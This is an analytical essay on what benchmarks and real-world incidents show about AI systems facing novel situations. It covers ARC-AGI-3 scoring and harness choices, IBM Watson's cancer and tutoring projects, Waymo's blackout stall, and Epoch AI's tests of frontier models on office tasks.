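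### What public and withheld games can show

A program can score 100 percent on the public games without any skill. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing one that replays moves people made. For this reason, ARC Prize keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists them, but they are self-reported, and ARC Prize verifies them only in exceptional cases.

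Bedi (2026) reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that an agent built on GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 percent by learning from manuals GPT-5.6 wrote. Gemini's result is useful evidence about learning from instructions, but the games were designed to test whether a player can play without them.

A win on a public game proves that a model can carry out the moves the game requires. A comparison such as OpenAI's on public games also measures the effect of a harness, as long as nobody tuned either version to those games. A score on withheld games supports the broader claim that the system can cope with games of this kind that neither it nor its builders have seen. Code-writing harnesses can compete on withheld games too. ARC Prize (2026), whose competition uses fully private games, awarded its first milestone prize to an entry in which a small open-source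 model plays by writing and running Python, much as with the Duke harness. Winning the prize does not by itself mean that the score was high.

According to Stanford's page on the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize publishes results for individual games in the public set but only overall scores for the withheld games. Outsiders therefore can't tell which withheld games a model failed or whether those games had something in common.

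It is also unclear which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as deliberately easier, but in its testing policy ARC Prize now calls them harder than the semi-private ones and expects lower scores on them. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones, which fits the earlier description. One model's scores can't settle which set is harder, since games may be hard for people and easy for a machine. This uncertainty makes it risky to compare scores from the two sets.

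### The human baseline and the squared penalty

The human baseline counts only people who finished a level, so it is a higher standard than the average tester's performance. The standard at launch, the second-best tester's result, was higher still. ARC Prize changed it after finding a level where an uninformed early choice could rule out the shortest solution. On such a level, one or two lucky players could set a standard that others could not meet through skill alone.

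OpenAI used ARC Prize's game logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48 percent. *momom2's Shortform*, an online forum post, puts the figure at roughly 40 to 80 percent and accuses ARC Prize of choosing its measures to guarantee high human scores and penalize anything below them. The complaint has some merit, because the launch slogan compared two different measures. The "100 percent" for people meant that at least two people finished each game, while the less than 1 percent for AI was an average efficiency score. But a different human baseline could not have closed the gap, since even 48 percent is about a hundred times the best launch model's 0.5 percent.

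The squared penalty is a separate choice. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a plain ratio would be too generous, because a player who needed twice as many actions as the baseline would still get 50 percent. But squaring is hard on people who are only slightly slow. Someone who takes 14 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 gets (10 ÷ 14)² = 51 percent, although most observers would say they had understood the level. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts that counting actions shows differences that counting wins does not, but it warns against treating human-like efficiency as the definition of good reasoning.

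The published data are detailed enough to check how much the formula matters on the public games. *Schema* gives the number of games each system won, and ARC Prize lists how many people tried and finished each game. Averaged over the 25 games, people's completion rate is 45 percent. (The figure for all attempts together is 42 percent, mainly because one fairly hard game accounts for 54 of the 342 attempts.)

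| Player | Official formula | Games completed |
|---|---|---|
| Average human tester | 48% (OpenAI's estimate) | 45% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 58.7% | 56% (14 of 25) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 62.3% | 60% (15 of 25) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Schema | 96.7% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Schema | 99.2% | 100% |

The two measures differ by less than four points in every row. Partial credit for unfinished games seems to roughly offset the penalty for wasted actions. But a system that used brute force to complete every level, taking four times as many actions as the baseline, would get 100 percent for completion and about 6 percent under the official formula.

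The harness affects these players' results far more than the formula does. An average human tester who tried all 25 games could expect to finish about 11. With ARC Prize's basic harness, none of the models tested for *Schema* won more than 6, but with ordinary coding software, Fable 5 and Sol won 14 and 15. Someone could therefore make these models look either worse or better than people at unfamiliar games by choosing the harness.

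### When the format is no longer new

A test can lose its novelty even while its tasks stay secret, as ARC Prize's older puzzles show. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7 percent on 100 withheld puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the original benchmark, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent earlier that year.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of the public training puzzles, and that ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training. It was therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from practice with the format. On 400 public evaluation puzzles, o3 scored 82.8 and 91.5 percent, somewhat higher than on the withheld ones. The small gap suggests that o3 had not simply memorised answers, but it doesn't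 rule out a benefit from practice with the format, because both sets use that format.

Gemini 3's use of ARC's colour code points to similar exposure. The model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" without having been told the code, so its training data almost certainly included ARC data. ARC Prize leaves open whether this sort of preparation is deliberate.

Developers can also prepare for tasks they have never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a model invents puzzles in the known format and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind them. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. If the withheld puzzles are of the same general kind, many will closely resemble training puzzles, leaving the model little to work out. In Chollet's terms, the generalisation difficulty falls even though none of the withheld puzzles leaked.

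Scores on ARC-AGI-3 may also partly reflect familiarity with the format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public. Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent, compared with about 20 percent for the Fable models. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored about the same as Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game built around common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

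Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games. It is some evidence of such training, but two benchmarks can also give different results because they measure somewhat different abilities, and no one can tell from Witness what data Anthropic used.

### Remedies and their costs

Withholding tasks prevents developers from training on the answers, but a tester has to send the tasks to a company's servers to test its model. ARC Prize requires model providers to agree not to retain the data, and it normally disables web search because a search could leak a task. It calls the set "semi-private" because it still expects that some tasks may leak over time. It monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores, since a change can be a sign of exposure. However, secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the tasks for flaws or studying a model's failures on them.

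New tasks reduce the benefit of earlier practice more if they also come in a new format. ARC Prize intends to release a new version of its benchmark about once a year, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls ARC-AGI-3 the first major format change since 2019. ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured-grid puzzles, so practice with the old version could still help. The drawback of changing the format is that scores are no longer comparable, so nobody can tell from a model's results on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 whether it has improved.

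Making new games is also expensive. ARC Prize tried out 414 candidate games to get 135. If each of the 486 testers attended one session, their basic fees alone totaled at least $56,000. Testing the models adds to the cost. ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs cost more.

It would be much easier for developers to report how they prepared a model for a test. They could state whether they had trained it on public tasks, on generated imitations or on neither, and let testers compare it with a version that had no such training. OpenAI's disclosure about o3 was useful but gave no further details. However, outsiders cannot verify such statements about a commercial model. ARC Prize partly relies on commercial incentives instead. It generally tests models from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, because it reasons that these companies need models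 that work for many customers and not just on one benchmark.

An independent private test such as Witness offers another check, because a developer is less likely to prepare for a test that attracts little attention. This protection weakens as the test becomes better known.

### Which set-up should count?

ARC Prize prefers a generic harness because it wants to measure the model's general ability. Its human testers get no briefing or special tools, and it argues that a general intelligence should not need software built for the task. If an engineer puts a good strategy into the harness, the score partly measures the engineer's skill. Using the same minimal interface for every model also makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

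The comparison with people is also the weak point in this argument. Human testers could remember what they were thinking when they pressed the last key, whereas the Standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every move, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test in this respect. ARC Prize can reply that a model can keep written notes, and that Astra did this well enough to score 62.7 percent. But a model has to choose what to write down before it is clear which thoughts will be useful, which a person does not have to do.

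OpenAI argues that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation, so testers should use the settings that best match real use. It trains its models to draw on their earlier reasoning, and its own products preserve that reasoning. This is a good argument for a customer choosing a product, but it is less helpful for working out why one product did better than another, because each model would run with its developer's own software.

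The two sides disagree less than readers might think from their headline numbers. In comments reported by The Decoder, Chollet rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. He concedes that different settings create "a potential parity issue" and wants testers to report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both of its harnesses under separate labels.

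Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, withholds judgment for a different reason. He finds the system impressive and welcomes its use of explicit symbolic models of the games, but says the key question is how robust that capability is. He suspects Astra will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also notes that enthusiasts got early access to the model and sceptics did not, and he calls his assessment very tentative.

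His caution is reasonable, because both of Astra's scores come from the same games, all with fixed rules and definite goals. A better harness can raise the score on those games without providing evidence about other kinds of task. But unless critics say what would satisfy them, no result may ever count as "robust". Marcus does point to ten tasks from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, and says that, as far as he knows, no AI has succeeded at any of them.

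A more direct test of robustness could use a game that Astra has already mastered. The tester would swap the functions of two keys or change a rule halfway through, keep the harness the same, and give people the same altered game. If Astra lost much more of its score than they did, Marcus's doubts would have strong support. If it recovered as quickly as they did, the evidence for a robust ability would be much stronger than it is now, at least for games of this kind.

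## What happens when systems in use meet unplanned situations

In the experiments described so far, testers deliberately changed a rule, a board or an opponent. Systems in ordinary use also meet changes that nobody planned as tests, such as when a hospital replaces its records system, a pupil answers every question with "I don't know", or a city loses power on the Saturday before Christmas. Such events can expose weaknesses that no test designer thought to look for, but they are harder to learn from than experiments because several things usually change at once and nobody can repeat the day without the unexpected event.

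### Watson at a cancer hospital

After Watson's win on *Jeopardy!*, IBM applied the technology to medicine. In 2012, it began work with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, on a program called the Oncology Expert Advisor. According to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), the program was meant to analyse the medical records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients to help doctors advise on care and match patients with clinical trials. The hospital put the project on hold late in 2016, after spending $62.1 million without bringing the program into clinical use.

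The main official document on the project, a university audit, does not establish that Watson failed because it was a quiz machine working outside its quiz, though the project looks like an example of that. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*, the audit was titled "Special Review of Procurement Procedures" and dealt mainly with procurement. The same outlet's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* reports that the 48 pages do not evaluate the program's scientific or functional capabilities, so judging the quality of Watson's advice requires other sources.

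The auditors did find serious problems with the contracts. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that the hospital skirted the university's purchasing rules. Lynda Chin, who led the project, arranged agreements with IBM and with the consultancy PwC, which was supposed to write a business plan for the resulting products. A press account carried by MacSurfer says that most of these agreements did not go through a competitive process. These problems are not evidence about the software's quality, since a hospital can break its own rules and still buy an excellent program.

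The project's aims also kept changing. Best Practice AI, a website that collects case studies, quotes a Forbes report that the team worked first on one type of leukaemia, then on another, then on lung cancer. Watson was poorly suited to this because people had to adapt it to each new field with fresh data, as IBM's engineers had done for the TREC questions. Forbes also reported that planned pilots at two other hospitals never happened. Those pilots would have been the project's best test of novelty, because Watson would have had to handle patients and notes from places its builders had not prepared it for.

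The clearest case of changed conditions came when MD Anderson changed the software that holds its patient records and nobody updated the Oncology Expert Advisor to match. Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* explains that the program therefore could not be used with current patient data. The diseases stayed the same, but the records arrived in a different format. This novelty did stop the program from working, but the same change would have disabled almost any software that read the old records, however simple, and engineers could presumably have written a new connection. IBM's team had made a comparable repair before the *Jeopardy!* match, after discovering that accuracy dropped by 10 percent on clues from about the mid-1980s onwards, as Ferrucci recalls in Aventine's podcast.

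The only figure on the quality of the advice comes from IBM. Best Practice AI quotes the company as saying that the program agreed with experts 90 percent of the time and that the project was a success. The 90 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing which patients the comparison included or how often the experts agreed with one another. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients need the standard treatment and 10 need something else. A program that always recommended the standard treatment would agree with the experts on 90 percent of patients and be wrong about every unusual one. IBM's program may have done much better on unusual patients, but we can't tell from this figure.

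IBM's marketing went well beyond such evidence. In a television clip from about 2016, included in the podcast, IBM's John Kelly said "we're in cancer now" and explained that leading oncologists had told the company what data to feed Watson. Casey Ross, a journalist, says in the episode that IBM over-promised and under-delivered. IBM failed to check its claim before making it, and that would have been a failure even if the program had later succeeded.

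The audit and the reporting explain why the project stalled, but they don't establish that Watson failed at unfamiliar medical cases. The university doesn't seem to have considered the idea hopeless. Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* reports that the university was inviting proposals from new partners for "cognitive computing" in cancer treatment, and that IBM could apply again. The case also can't count against everything IBM sold to hospitals, because the company told STAT, a health news outlet, that Chin's project was separate from its product Watson for Oncology.

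### Watson as a tutor

IBM's attempt to build a tutor is better evidence about the technology, because people who worked on it have described what happened when pupils used it. Satya Nitta, the IBM researcher who led the effort, told Toppo that he persuaded the company to spend more than $100 million. He had 130 technologists on four continents, and IBM's partners were Sesame Workshop, which makes *Sesame Street*, and the publisher Pearson. One plan was a talking Elmo doll that would assess children's skills through short conversations.

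Nitta's team tested its lessons on pupils in classrooms and in the laboratory. The pupils had to write answers in their own words instead of picking from a list. Some typed "IDK" (I don't know), and even those who engaged gave shorter and shorter answers. The tutor had "little to no discernible impact" on learning, and by 2017 the project had essentially ended.

Kristen DiCerbo, an educational psychologist who spent more than a year on the project at Pearson, describes a different problem. About 20 of her colleagues trained Watson on thousands of students' answers to textbook questions. At first it seemed to work. But whenever a student's question strayed from what Watson had been prepared for, it gave no answer or one that made no sense. This is much closer to a failure caused by novelty, because the preparation covered a set of known questions and students in conversation soon ask others.

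Later technology helps to separate the two problems. In 2022 DiCerbo, by then at the education non-profit Khan Academy, tried an early version of GPT-4, which could hold the kind of open conversation that Watson could not. When one student asked it about the green light in *The Great Gatsby*, it asked her whether she had hopes and dreams just out of reach. This model, which had much broader training, had largely overcome the difficulty with unexpected questions.

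It had not clearly solved the problem of bored pupils. Nitta maintains that people won't spend enough time with a chatbot to master a subject unless something else motivates them, and that he would need several years of independent research to change his mind. Jeremy Roschelle, a learning scientist, points out that use of most educational technology drops off once the newness fades. If they are right, pupils may have typed "IDK" because children tire of software even when it understands them, so those replies don't show that Watson was bad at handling the unexpected.

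DiCerbo and Nitta each had reasons to remember the project as they did. DiCerbo's employer offers an AI tutor built on GPT-4, and Nitta later founded a company whose AI assists teachers instead of replacing them. But their accounts are compatible, and DiCerbo does not oversell the tutor, which she calls a tool that can help a student "get unstuck", not a replacement for a person.

### Robotaxis in a blackout

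On December 20, 2025, a power cut left about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco without electricity and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at or near dark intersections and blocked traffic. City officials asked residents to stay off the streets, and Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo said in a statement three days later that its software already treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each car halts and then takes its turn. Sometimes, though, a car sends staff a request to confirm its assessment of the situation. Waymo had adopted these checks out of caution when it was running fewer cars. In the blackout, so many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some of them waited too long for a reply.

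An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5. Every car gets a prompt reply. If the rate jumps to 30 a minute, 10 more requests go unanswered each minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes:

300 ÷ 20 = 15

No car in this example became worse at driving. In a test with one car and one dark traffic light, the car would have asked for help, received an answer and driven on. The failure came from thousands of these encounters happening at once, which was unexpected and overwhelmed the people the cars relied on. The pictures of stranded cars suggested a different kind of novelty, in the situation each car faced. The failure was one of the whole service, much as a score on ARC-AGI-3 belongs to a model together with its harness.

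Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and that it would revise its emergency plans. As with Watson, engineers did the adapting after the event. The change may have a drawback, because a car that checks with staff less often gives them fewer chances to catch a mistake. The California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state agencies that regulate robotaxis, said it was looking into the incident, so Waymo's explanation would not be the only one. But Waymo had the records of what its cars and staff did, while outsiders had mostly videos.

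### Why one incident does not give a rate

According to the same statement, Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Companies rarely publish a count of surprises that a system handled well, and this one puts the failures in context. But calculating a failure rate also requires the number of crossings that went wrong. If another 70 had gone wrong, the rate would be about 1 percent, and if another 700 had, it would be about 9 percent. We can't tell from the videos which rate is closer to the truth, because people film cars that block a junction and ignore those that drive through it.

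Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The data end in January 2025, before the blackout, but including that day would probably have changed little, because a car that sits in a junction for 15 minutes doesn't count as a crash, even if it delays an ambulance.

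One bad Saturday doesn't cancel the cars' good record over tens of millions of miles. But blackouts account for a tiny share of those miles, so the record is weak evidence of how the cars cope with them. There is about one day of relevant evidence on how they cope with a citywide emergency.

There was also no control group. Human drivers get confused at dark traffic lights too, and the blackout would have caused jams even without robotaxis. Measuring what Waymo's cars added would require comparing similar intersections with and without them, or comparing their delays with those of ordinary taxis on the same streets. Even then, the result would apply only to a service with that number of cars and staff, and both change from month to month.

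A single incident can still refute a claim that something will not happen. The blackout in December 2025 showed that a fleet can have a rule for dark signals and still be unprepared for a power cut. Before then, a planner might have assumed that the rule was enough.

### Frontier models on office work

Researchers can give AI systems real work and judge the results, which keeps some of the realism of field evidence and adds a measured standard. Epoch AI has done this with its own jobs. *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes picking tasks that people do regularly, testing how well AI does them, and repeating the tests as models improve. The article accepts that such evaluation is subjective. In the first trial, by the researcher Anson Ho, AI failed all the tasks.

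In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were then the two highest-ranked models on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so leading on benchmarks was not enough for this work.

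A round published a month earlier tested slightly older models. It covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI judged the output against rubrics, lists of requirements that a human employee's work would also have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. They add that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

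A score of 65 percent may leave more than a third of the work to do, because the missing requirements may be the hard ones and somebody has to find the faults before fixing them. Meeting every requirement is also much harder than meeting most, because small chances of failure add up, just as a system that rarely breaks a rule could still fail a long Gardner test. With 20 independent requirements and a 98 percent chance of meeting each, a model would meet them all only about two times in three.

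Other trials show the same gap between partial and complete success, though their scores measure different things.

| Trial | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Requirements met, on average | 65% (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
| AA-Briefcase | Tasks with every requirement met | 3% (Fable 5) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects at least as good as a professional's | 15.8% (Fable 5) |

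AA-Briefcase sets 91 tasks from simulated projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of source files such as emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the kinds of error change as models improve, and that weaker models still fail at basic execution. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge the results. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score has risen to 15.8 percent, from 2.5 percent when the index first appeared. The newer models also ran with better software around them, so the rise is not due to the models alone.

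### Were the office tasks unfamiliar?

GPT-6 Astra made the most instructive error in the October round, when it had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a token budget, the limit on how much text each model could produce. As a result, 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Little about this situation was obviously unfamiliar. Token limits are routine in such experiments, and a blank answer is a well-known sign that the limit is too low. A careful researcher would have looked at a few of the empty runs before drawing a conclusion. The error looks more like a failure to question a surprising result than a failure to understand a new kind of task. However, the instructions did not mention the problem, so Astra had to notice it on its own.

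Unfamiliarity is a more plausible explanation for the faults in the graphic that Fable 5.1 designed. The model received many examples of Epoch AI's style and had to work out what they had in common, which resembles learning a hidden rule. Its chart was cluttered with too much information, while a human designer's was clean and simple. Hong and colleagues say that models were generally worse at picking up patterns from examples, and at tasks that need judgement, than at clearly defined work such as coding. But clutter is a fault in almost any house style, so the unfamiliar style may not have been the obstacle. Epoch AI could have tested this by asking for the same chart in a common style and comparing the results.

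The published examples therefore don't prove that unfamiliarity caused any of the errors. Difficulty, vague instructions or the length of the task could also explain them. The human designer had presumably made many charts for Epoch AI before, which is an advantage unrelated to general ability. A designer on their first day in the job would be a fairer comparison for a model that had only just seen the examples.

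Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that even these tests use well-defined, largely self-contained tasks, so a high score would not show that AI can do a whole job. An employee also has to deal with a client who changes her mind, or notice that nobody needs a report any more. Epoch AI's trial comes closer to a real job by making models gather context and use tools.

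People who use the newest models report surprises of both kinds. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That would fit the pattern in Epoch AI's October round, but it is one commentator's summary of mostly negative feedback. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to light the keys and read the knob, and wrote six games that ran on the first attempt.

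The keyboard is a good example of coping with an unplanned situation, and the blackout is a good example of failing to, but both are weak evidence of how often either happens. Successes can also disappear from the record. Epoch AI removed the task of making basic charts from its October round because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI has partly automated that step in its daily work, and the tasks that remain in the test are the ones that models still fail.
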